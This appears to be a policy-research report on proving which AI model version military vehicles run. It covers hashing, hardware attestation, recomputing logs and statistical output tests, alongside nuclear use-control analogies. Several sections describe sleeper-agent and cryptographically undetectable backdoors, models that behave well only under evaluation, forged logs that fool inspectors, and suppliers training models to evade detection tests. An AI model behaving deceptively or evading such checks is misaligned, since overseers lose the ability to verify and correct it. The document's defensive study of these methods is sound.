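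Version sovereignty gives a state the exclusive right to decide which version of a model is permitted, but it doesn't ensure that the permitted version is the one running. A state may choose version 7 and still run version 8 because a technician loaded the wrong file. The proposed log would help investigators afterwards, but if it simply copies the label that the model's software supplies, it will repeat any error in the label.

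When no approved model is available, a system that stops completely may be safer than one that continues, but Wei and Shu consider it strategically brittle if nothing can replace the model. A vehicle could instead return to the last approved version of its model. The approving authority would then have to keep that version on its list and check the stored copy as carefully as the one in use.

### Interchangeable software

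The Pentagon's January strategy requires program managers to use modular open architectures for AI systems. These designs have published interfaces, so another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. This reduces dependence on any one supplier and makes it easier to remove a faulty model.

It also multiplies the configurations that need approval. One weapon may contain separate AI components for recognizing patterns, combining sensor data, navigating, predicting maintenance and supporting decisions, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report cited by Fudan University. If each of these five components has three approved versions, there are 243 possible combinations.

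Approving each component separately would not be enough. Suppose a drone's targeting software acts when the recognition model's confidence that an object is a tank is at least 80 percent. The old model scored tanks at about 90 percent and tractors at about 60. A new model from another company distinguishes them better, but scores tanks at 97 and tractors at 85. The new model fits the interface because it uses the same format, but the drone now treats tractors as tanks. The Air Force rejects piecemeal certification of nuclear critical software for a related reason.

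The fleets that might use such software are likely to grow. The administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Working Group from $225 million to $55 billion for fiscal year 2027. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' separate drone programs under one four-star headquarters and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the early milestones, including guidance to the services, career fields for robotics specialists, talks with Congress about legal authorities and the nomination of a commander. None of these milestones makes anyone responsible for approving AI models or recording where each version is running.

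### No public rule on proving the running version

None of the three main American documents requires a fielded system to prove which model version it is running. Directive 3000.09 comes closest. Its general provisions require commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and certification, designers to protect them against tampering, and the operator's display to give clear feedback on the system's status. A program office could meet the display requirement with a screen that shows a file's name without verifying the file.

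The January strategy measures how fast models reach users and how much those users use them, but not whether the right model arrived. The June memorandum ordered standard methods for testing AI, including "conformity verification" of high-security systems, for internal review by 3 October 2026. It does not define the term, but "conformity verification" would naturally mean checking that a system matches its approved description. An annex to the memorandum will be classified, and the methods may be too, so a requirement for proof could exist without the public knowing.

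A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams file this record with other evidence about the software so that officials can trace the parts that AI helped to produce. The record helps to explain where a fault came from, but because it covers only the AI used during development, it gives no evidence about the model inside a vehicle.

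Allied and international texts are even more general. As Wei and Shu describe it, NATO's revised AI strategy stresses testing, responsible use and interoperability, none of which requires showing which version of a system is running. Wei and Shu suggest that allies could use different models if they shared standards for recording where data came from, logging decisions and obtaining human approval. That would suit an alliance whose members buy from different companies, but a joint commander would need a separate approved list for each country's systems.

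American and Russian delegates to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons secured the removal of draft requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", according to a Washington Post report cited in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. A rule requiring proof of which model version a system runs would be far more specific than those requirements.

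Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, has proposed making a weapon's permission to attack depend on its model version. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he considers a munition that may attack within limits set by a commander but loses that permission when jamming degrades its sensors. He argues that one clear sensor reading should not restore it, because an enemy could switch the jamming on and off to control when the weapon may fire. Restoring permission should require lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source or new input from an operator. If the model version then changes before the weapon acts, the restored permission should lapse.

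Oktenli anticipates the objection that an enemy could create a safe area by jamming continuously. He would let the weapon keep functions that do not depend on the lost evidence, such as navigating, relaying data or returning to base. After a change of model version, a munition could likewise stay in the air but be unable to attack until an operator renewed its permission. The part of the weapon that enforces the permission would have to be able to identify the model without relying on the model's own label.

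## 2024 to 2026: Checking which model a system is running

An inspector can identify a model without relying on its label by hashing its files, getting a signed report from the hardware that loaded them, recomputing some of its outputs on a trusted machine, or testing its outputs statistically. Hashing requires access to the files, but a statistical test requires only outputs and something to compare them with.

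Researchers developed many of these methods for customers of commercial AI services, who see a model's answers but not the computer that produces them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as running a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers or reusing an old answer to a similar question. A military has to worry more about ordinary mistakes and enemies than about a provider cutting costs.

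### Hashing the files

A manifest lists the files in an approved configuration and the hash of each one. The approving authority signs the manifest with a private key. Every vehicle holds the matching public key, which can verify the signature but cannot create one. The vehicle verifies the signature, hashes its own files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the vehicle's drive reads 2 gigabytes a second and its processor can hash at that speed, the check takes 70 seconds. At half a gigabyte a second, it takes nearly five minutes. A thousand vehicles can run the check at the same time, and each transmits only a 32-byte hash. Sending the whole file to headquarters over a 10-megabit-per-second radio link would take each vehicle about 31 hours.

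The processor may be slower than the drive because a standard hash function works through a file from beginning to end. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes dividing the file into blocks and hashing them in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run large models. The software then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. If engineers divide the 140 gigabytes into 140 blocks and later change one, they rehash only that block and recalculate about eight combined hashes.

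It is safer for a vehicle to hash a model's files as it loads them than to hash them hours earlier, because someone could change them in between. Even then, the running model can differ from the file, because some inference programs can round 16-bit weights to 4 bits while loading them. The file's hash would still match, but the model in memory would occupy about 35 gigabytes and might give different answers.

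The manifest therefore has to cover much more than the weights:

| Item | Possible effect of an unrecorded change |
|---|---|
| Adapters, which are small files of extra weights added to a finished model | The model behaves differently although the main file is unchanged |
| Inference program, libraries and drivers | The calculations differ, or a fault affects how the program selects outputs |
| Number format in memory | Coarser rounding changes some answers |
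| Tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model reads | The model receives a different input from the same text |
| Standing instructions | The model follows different rules |
| Sampling settings, which control randomness | The model chooses unlikely outputs more often |
| Tools and permissions | The model can take actions that nobody tested |
| Maps and other reference data | The model works from different facts |
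| Filters and confidence thresholds | The vehicle acts on outputs it would previously have ignored |

*FlashProve-Next* similarly has the provider commit to a configuration that includes the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule. It argues that the record must describe the system that actually runs, including all its shortcuts for speed, and not a simplified version made for the check.

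An old manifest's signature remains valid. If the authority withdraws version 6 because of a fault, someone could reinstall it with its original manifest, and it would pass the check. Each vehicle therefore needs a protected record of the oldest version it may run, and the authority has to update that record if it decides to return to an earlier version.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends six controls for the weights of a deployed model. They restrict access to the weights, encrypt them, and keep them on secure servers instead of local devices. None specifically includes a signature or hash comparison, and the controls mainly address theft. A vehicle that has to work while an enemy jams its radio also cannot rely on weights stored on a distant server.

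### Signed reports from the hardware

In attestation, the vehicle's hardware does the hashing and signing, so corrupted software cannot simply skip the comparison and report a match. A valid report is evidence of what a chip holding the signing key recorded during loading, but not of later changes in memory.

*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way to keep checking language models that run on a user's own device. The hardware verifies the boot program and the core of the operating system before they run. A timer in a protected part of the processor then periodically triggers a check of a few of the model's layers. If a check fails, the device raises an alarm and resets.

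Checking a few layers at a time is fast, and repeated rounds make up for the layers that each one skips. Suppose someone has altered one of a model's 80 layers and each round checks four at random. One round has a 5 percent chance of finding the change, but sixty rounds have about a 95 percent chance. *AttestLLM* is meant to protect intellectual property, so stopping the model is a safe response to a failed check. The automatic reset is less suitable for a drone in flight, which might crash.

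All attestation depends on assumptions about the chip. Its key must still be secret, the manufacturer must have issued such keys only to genuine chips, and the hashing circuits and start-up code must work properly. The chip must also be part of the computer that controls the vehicle. Otherwise, a genuine chip could run the approved model and produce accurate reports while a different computer drove the vehicle.

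The quality of commercial security chips is another concern. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how AI chips could support international agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that manufacturers usually design them to resist less determined attackers than governments face. Manufacturers also rush new chips to market, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge their security. Aarne and Petrie think open-source designs reviewed by experts could be much more secure, although a reviewer might still miss a subtle weakness that a designer had planted.

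A chip's security features may not cover a large model either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing GPU features for isolating and verifying computations did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. This matters for the 140-gigabyte model, which does not fit in the memory of many single GPUs.

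*Michscan* (2025) describes a check that does not depend on the chip's own report. It looks for alterations to very small models in devices such as remote sensors and medical equipment by measuring the device's power use while the model runs. The inspector needs neither the weights nor the cooperation of the model's owner.

### Recomputing logged outputs

A trusted computer can also run the approved configuration on the vehicle's inputs and compare its outputs with the vehicle's. The vehicle must log its inputs, its outputs and the seed, a number that determines the random choices a language model makes as it writes. When the vehicle returns, inspectors recompute a random sample of the log. This often takes less computer time than producing the original outputs, because a finished text can be processed all at once instead of generated word by word. A munition that destroys itself leaves no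 log unless it transmits one first.

Inspectors cannot simply demand identical answers, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds the sum back to 100 after adding each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of addition varies between GPUs, and on a single GPU it varies with the workload. When two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change the model's choice and then all the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different outputs.

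Their own method measures the size of each disagreement. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each possible token, the model calculates a score, and the sampling program adds random noise multiplied by a setting called the temperature. It then selects the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The shared seed gives the inspector's computer the same noise, so if the vehicle is running the approved configuration, the totals should differ only through rounding. For each logged token, the penalty is the highest total the inspector's computer calculates minus its total for that token. If the inspector's computer calculates 9.31 for "left" and 9.30 for "right", and the vehicle logged "right", the penalty is 0.01, which could easily be rounding. A penalty of 4 would be suspicious. Inspectors average the penalties over many tokens and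 raise an alarm if the average is higher than they have measured on machines known to be correct.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they collected about a million tokens from each of nine configurations. Some configurations were correct but used different GPUs or software, while others contained one deliberate error. When the model and seed were right, over 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly.

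The method distinguished models rounded to 4 bits from correct ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It scored above 0.999, measured at false-alarm rates of up to 1 percent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the two smaller models, detecting a subtler change, rounding only the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Evidence accumulates slowly because a model with a minor error still produces the correct token most of the time.

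Differences between machines caused more trouble with the largest model. When the researchers accepted several types of GPU as correct, the standard method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a bug that, for 1 percent of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely options. The researchers could detect these errors by giving more weight to rare large penalties, or by using the same type of GPU and software as the provider. One widely used program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit rounding did, and the researchers excluded it from the main results for that model. The approving authority has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable, because the statistics only measure its size.

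A military with standardized computers can check which model is running more easily than a customer comparing commercial services can. If the model, software and type of GPU are fixed, engineers can use slower calculation methods that always give the same result. Inspectors could then require an exact match, much as verifiers of nuclear software compare two compiled programs bit for bit.

Recomputation can also reveal faults that a hash check would pass. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the program from choosing the most likely tokens, so the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If an authority had approved and hashed that program, every copy would have matched the manifest, but a separate, correct implementation would have given different answers.

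Recording the model's internal activity along with its outputs makes detection faster. With compressed records of this activity, the researchers detected 4-bit rounding from only two tokens. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that such a record shows only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write something else and then run the approved model over it to make a matching record.

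Commercial researchers can partly discount this kind of cheating because it isn't profitable. *FlashProve-Next* argues that producing a convincing record afterwards takes at least as much computing as doing the work properly. That would deter a company that wants to save on computing, but not an enemy who has gained control of a vehicle. The enemy could use the approved model to produce the log while another model steers, so inspectors must also compare the log with what the vehicle actually did.

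A zero-knowledge proof can in principle remove the need to recompute anything, because it lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, and preparation would take another 23. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by auditing only some requests and proving a measure of how far each audited answer departs from the claimed model. The measure tolerates rounding and the method needs no trusted GPU, but the provider still has to cooperate.

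### Testing the outputs alone

If a supplier runs the model and the military sees only its answers, an inspector can still test whether the answers look like the approved model's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected one set of answers from a reference copy and another from the service under test. They defined the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which both have the same token. Their test statistic was:

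average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the same model produced both sets, the result should be close to zero. A large value suggests that the models or settings differ.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts at a time, each asking a model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. They collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt and accepted a 5 percent risk of flagging an unchanged model. They tested models that had been rounded or watermarked, meaning altered to leave a statistical pattern that makes their text traceable. For the median alteration, the test detected the change 77.4 percent of the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. When it compared characters instead of tokens, it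 always detected a switch to a different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected a switch between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions only 75 percent of the time.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, chance alone would flag only one or two. Some of the other twenty may also have been running altered models, because the test often misses changes. The result does not show that the eleven were dishonest, since a programming error could have the same effect.

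*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for a harder case, in which a service sends only some requests to a substitute model. The tester asks the model for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at random output are biased in their own way. A classifier learns these biases from samples whose source is known. On a series of related models, the test distinguished the right one from the others with a score of 0.99 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. When 30 percent of requests went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of tests. The 85 percent applies only to pairs of models that the researchers had found easy enough to tell apart.

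A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one audit can be a nuisance across a fleet. If a military tested 1,000 vehicles running the correct model every day, a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent would produce about 17 false alarms a day. Operators might soon ignore the alarms, or commanders might take vehicles out of service when nothing is wrong with them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared different providers' versions of the same advertised model and detected differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these to rounding and to the calculation software. A contract that specifies only a model's name would leave the supplier free to deliver noticeably different products. They also cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate the answers that such tests check for. A statistical test may therefore catch mistakes and careless cheating but miss a supplier or enemy who has prepared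 for it.

These tests need reference answers from a trusted source. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that without the reference weights, an outsider can tell whether a service's answers have changed since earlier samples, but not which closed model it is running. A military that bought access to a closed model without receiving a copy could detect some unannounced updates, but it could not prove that the original version was the approved one.

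The evidence on recomputation and statistical testing comes mainly from civilian computing. Karvonen and colleagues used large data-center GPUs, while Gao's and Zhang's teams audited commercial services. Work on smaller hardware includes *AttestLLM*, *Michscan* and *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), but none of these experiments tested a military vehicle. Tests designed for text would also need to be adapted for a model that recognizes tanks, for example by comparing its answers on a fixed set of images. Unclassified research shows little about how well any of these methods works amid vibration, heat, jamming and limited power.

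### Why an approved model can still be unsafe

All four methods compare a running model with an approved one. If the approved model mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, every vehicle running a copy will make the same mistake and still pass. The approved file may also contain a backdoor, a behavior that someone has trained into the weights to appear only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Copying the file to a thousand vehicles would then give all of them the backdoor.

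*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in other circumstances, such as when their instructions mentioned a certain year. These "sleeper agents" pass standard safety tests because the tests do not contain the trigger, which can look innocuous. A target-recognition model could perform well in every trial and fail only when an image contained a particular pattern painted on a roof.

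Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical examination can find certain backdoors. One of their constructions can be added to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It checks whether small details of an input contain a valid digital signature, which relies on the same mathematics that protects a signed manifest. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the saboteur wants. Only someone with the secret key can create such an input. An examiner who can submit inputs and read the answers, but cannot see the weights, cannot feasibly find any input on which the altered model differs from the original.

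An examiner with the weights might notice the extra component. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even an examiner with the complete weights and training data could not detect a backdoor they designed for two simple types of model. These are random Fourier feature models and random networks with one hidden layer, both much simpler than modern language models. The saboteur follows the training procedure correctly and manipulates only the random numbers it uses. Their paper leaves open whether the proof extends to other popular training methods. The proof rules out a practical scanner that works on every kind of model, but it does not show that backdoors in language models are always undetectable.

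Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since the signature-based type can survive it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer could instead verify the training itself and supply its random numbers. This would be practical if the military designed the training and only rented computers for it. It is much harder if the military hired the supplier for its expertise, as is presumably the case.

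### Searching for hidden triggers

Experiments with deliberately altered models have been more encouraging than the theory. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a sleeper agent's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these classifiers recognized triggered behavior with a score above 0.99, although their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. But the classifiers detect a backdoor while the model is responding to the trigger, whereas an authority approving a file in advance must find the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

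Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors activated by a trigger in the prompt. The scanner prompts the model with formatting markers that can make it repeat fragments of its training data, which sometimes include the trigger. It then tests promising fragments for two effects: the model's attention concentrates unusually on the trigger, with almost none on the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. Backdoors often respond to an incomplete or misspelled trigger, so the scanner does not have to find the exact text.

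According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 altered models with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 percent. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. The company has not tested it on models that also process images, so many military recognition systems would fall outside its tested range.

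The scanner also depends on the model having memorized the examples that created the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorization (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Their alternative takes a model believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behavior. The examiner then gives both models a larger set of prompts and looks for those on which their activity differs most.

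In one test, the suspect model responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. Prompts on related subjects also produced large differences, so an examiner could have guessed the topic without knowing the trigger. Across eight models with backdoors, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for placing relevant groups of prompts among its top ten. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 or less. The rankings can therefore give an examiner useful leads, but they are not conclusive. The test also somewhat favored the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

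A system can also check each input while it operates. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for language models with adapters. In tests on 12,475 inputs with triggers and the same number without, it rejected 98.5 percent of the triggered inputs and 3.4 percent of the clean ones. Triggers would probably be much rarer in the field. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, the system would reject about 340 harmless inputs for each trigger it caught.

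Finding a trigger may not reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response. Suppressing other features stopped the switch. Any repair to the weights would create a new configuration, which would need its own tests and manifest.

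### Proving a drone's configuration to another state

A military can use all these methods on its own systems, but a rival has no reason to trust the results. Petrie and colleagues proposed a solution, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in an April 2025 report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out and signs statements about the chip's work. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key and could also disable the AI chip permanently. The design would be public so that every state could examine it.

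Petrie and colleagues suggest, more tentatively than for data centers, that such hardware in a drone could verify claims about its configuration, including the limits programmed into its behavior. A state might want to show that its drones require human approval before an attack, so that rivals are less afraid of an accidental war. But they warn that making sure nobody can swap out the chip in a conflict "is a very difficult problem". Even if inspectors verified every drone in peacetime, the owner could replace the chips on the first day of a war.

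Aarne and Petrie raise other difficulties. Someone would have to turn a political commitment, such as keeping a human involved, into a rule that a processor can check. Foreign inspectors would also need to confirm that the chip controls the drone without learning too much about the rest of the drone. A state could stop providing reports at any time, although it might continue if it valued its rival's reports and expected the rival to stop in response.

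A chip that enforces rules as well as reporting on them would give a stronger guarantee, but it could stop a force from fighting. Under one option in the design, chips would stop working unless they received a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If states did not trust a common design, each AI chip could have two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and lock whenever their outputs differed. In either case, a fault or a blocked update could disable weapons that their owner was using properly.

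Manufacturing also needs supervision, and Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. They calculate a 63 percent chance of finding a problem this way if 1,000 devices were compromised. If only ten were, the chance would be about 1 percent, so sampling protects a large fleet better than it protects a few especially important weapons.

They also see a domestic use for the hardware. If a country's military consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country, so a government might want strong evidence that the systems obeyed the lawful chain of command. A unit that wanted to run a different model might still swap the chips, because it would have the vehicles in its own workshops.

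## Which nuclear practices transfer to certifying model versions

Writers who compare nuclear weapons with AI have mostly looked at treaties rather than locks and codes. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how states verify nonproliferation treaties, American and Soviet arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, although it has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Baker concludes that inspecting the specialized chips used to train large models need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that engineers first develop secure, affordable inspection methods that protect secrets. This conclusion applies to industrial data centers, but a drone running a small model on one chip gives inspectors much less to find.

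*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical that these practices transfer. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors had to tell them apart. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. The paper argues that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behavior before it happens, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

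A military wants to know whether a model is the approved one and whether it is safe. This criticism is sound, but it applies only to the second question. A hash can identify the approved model more reliably than a measurement can identify a missile, but it gives no evidence that the model is safe.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies govern the models they use internally, cites the Air Force's instructions on nuclear surety and tamper control. But the treaty comparisons concern agreements between states, whereas use control operates within one country's forces. Judgments about which use-control practices suit AI models are therefore inferred from the nuclear record, and nobody has publicly tested them on a military fleet.

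### Split authority to release a model

The people who hold a nuclear weapon usually cannot enable it alone, because somebody elsewhere has the code. Similarly, a vehicle could install a model only if two organizations, such as the command that operates the vehicles and an office that certifies software, had signed the model's manifest. If three organizations held keys and any two could approve a model, the force could still release one after an attack destroyed one of the key holders.

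Splitting authority works only if the second organization is willing and able to refuse. Before 1977, Strategic Air Command left the Minuteman enable code with the launch crews, so the lock gave no protection beyond the crews' own restraint. An office that the Pentagon judges by how quickly it adopts new models would be a similarly poor choice for the second signature.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a stronger arrangement for a different purpose, a government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate them. Both the technical staff and the leadership could start an emergency pause.

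A military could copy this asymmetry by requiring two signatures to release a model but only one to withdraw it. A disloyal official could then withdraw a good model, so a withdrawal should normally return vehicles to an earlier approved version rather than disable them.

The number of releases is a harder problem. Suppose a force has 20 types of vehicle, each with five AI components, and replaces each component every seven weeks. The second organization would have to approve about 740 releases a year, or 14 a week, which leaves one full-time reviewer less than three hours for each. Split authority is easy to build into software, but it protects the force only if the second organization has enough time and staff to examine each release before signing it.

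### Authenticated update orders

A missile crew compares a launch message with a sealed authenticator, and a vehicle could similarly verify the signature on an order to change models. The nuclear practice works because the crew already has the material it needs to judge the message, and because very few people can read the codes in advance. A vehicle can also carry what it needs to check an order, with the advantage that this material doesn't have to be secret, because a public key can't be used to forge a signature.

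The private signing key needs stronger protection than an authenticator, because a thief could use it to sign any number of orders. Giving groups of vehicles separate keys would limit the damage, as separate PAL codes do for groups of weapons. Each order should identify the exact manifest and the vehicles it applies to, and include a serial number so that vehicles can reject an old order that someone has recorded and sent again.

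If jamming stops 60 of 1,000 vehicles from receiving an order to replace version 7, those 60 will keep running a version that headquarters believes it has retired. An expiry date on version 7 would prevent this, but an enemy could then disable vehicles by jamming them until the date passed. Expiry dates therefore suit a truck that returns to base every night better than a submarine drone that stays at sea for months.

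Of all the nuclear practices, authenticated orders need the least adaptation, although headquarters still needs attestation to confirm that each vehicle has switched.

### An independent verifier with secret tests

An independent verifier can test an AI model as easily as it can test arming software, and can withhold its tests from the developer in the same way. It can also copy the measures that protect a nuclear verifier from sabotage. For example, the U.S. Air Force requires a nuclear verifier to keep its tools, its procedures and the source code in a system that records each change so that whoever made the change cannot later deny it.

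The nuclear verifier also reads the source code, but reading a model's weights reveals little about what the model will do. Older automated weapons did not have this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the Aegis and Patriot defense systems as running simple if-then rules, so engineers can in principle specify their behavior completely. Nobody can do this for a neural network, so a model's verifier has to rely mainly on tests.

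If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 passes, the model might still fail once in 1,000 cases. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion, the limit for a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, would take about three billion tests. A computer that processed 1,000 images a second could run them in five weeks, but collecting and labelling that many realistic images would be impractical.

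The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the battlefield. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They warn that even a model trained on many landscapes can become unreliable in most of them if engineers keep adjusting it for the one where they test it. They say current certification procedures were developed for conventional systems and offer little guidance on measuring such failures.

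Secret tests help because developers cannot tune a model to images they have never seen. But each result reveals something about the tests, and each attempt gives the supplier another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 91 percent on 1,000 images, and a supplier submits ten retrained versions, each right 90 percent of the time. Each version has about a 16 percent chance of passing by luck. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is over 80 percent. A verifier therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep replacing the images, and both are harder when a new model arrives every seven weeks.

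Frequent releases also conflict with long examinations. If certification takes a year and a force starts certifying each new leading model as it appears, it will have seven or eight models under examination at any time. It can then field a new model every seven weeks, but each will be a year old. Hiring more verifiers would let the force field models more often, but only a shorter examination would make those models newer. With a three-week examination, a model would typically enter service with about four weeks of its lead left.

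A three-week examination could include a large set of secret tests, a scan for backdoors and a comparison with the previous version's errors, but not months of field trials in several climates. Such an examination may be adequate for software that helps analysts sort reports, but it is a poor basis for letting a weapon choose targets in a place where nobody has tested it. A force could start using the new model to sort reports at once and keep the older, better-tested model for choosing targets.

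Independence and secrecy therefore transfer to AI, but the source-code audit does not. A certificate issued without that audit provides much less assurance than an NSCCA, so officials should not treat the two as equivalent.

### A list of certified versions

The Air Force's Master Nuclear Certification List works because certified equipment changes slowly and keeps its identity between changes. Models also keep their identity, since a hash identifies a model better than a metal plate identifies a test set, but they change quickly. Air Force units review changes to their list once a month, and a force with many components, each replaced every seven weeks, would change its list several times between reviews. Vehicles would therefore need to receive a signed copy of the list automatically and check their components against it.

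The U.S. Air Force recommends listing certified software separately rather than combining it with uncertified software in one application, because combining them makes it hard to tell why an entry changed. A list of certified AI components could have separate entries for the weights, the standing instructions and the inference program. It would also need an entry for each approved combination.

Units that fear false mismatches have an incentive to keep old versions on the list. A limit of, say, two approved configurations per vehicle type would force somebody to decide which version to retire. The limit should leave room for the version vehicles return to after a withdrawal.

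A list also can't reveal systems that nobody has entered. Baker found that an early system for verifying nonproliferation focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite these inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. In a military fleet, the undeclared items are more likely to be spare computers, borrowed drones or a test vehicle that a unit took into the field. Comparing the list with purchasing and maintenance records would reveal some of them. This practice transfers well if distribution is automatic and the inventory is complete.

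### Separating weapon release from the model

Designers of nuclear weapon systems isolate critical software from programs that change often. In an automated vehicle, a small release program could similarly control the weapon while the AI model handled navigation and recognition. Engineers would certify the release program slowly but could replace the model as often as they liked.

A weapon that uses AI to find targets cannot follow the nuclear ban on input from frequently updated software, because it has to act on the model's output. If the model labels a tractor as a tank, the release program has no independent way to detect the error.

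The release program can enforce limits that it can check directly, such as the weapon's location, the time, the number of shots and whether an operator has consented. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country with powerful AI could reassure its rivals, explains why such limits are easier to enforce than broad ones. Restricting a weapon to firing only in response to an attack requires a complicated judgment about whether an attack has occurred, while restricting it to a certain area requires only determining its location. An enemy might still falsify the location data, but engineers have a narrower problem to solve.

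Suppose a release program allows an attack drone to fire at most six times, within a 20-by-20-kilometer area and a two-hour period. A faulty model could still attack tractors inside the area, but it could not attack a town 50 kilometers away or continue firing the next day. The limits still apply when the model changes, and the program that enforces them can be short enough for a verifier to read.

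Two details of the Air Force's nuclear software rules would suit this design. First, the Air Force suggests placing a small device between the main processor and a critical function. The processor regularly sends the device a "keep alive" message, and the device turns the function off if the messages stop for a set time. Engineers can examine the device thoroughly because it does only one thing. Second, the Air Force warns against any system that pre-arms a weapon automatically unless the operator intervenes, and a drone that attacks unless somebody objects has the same defect.

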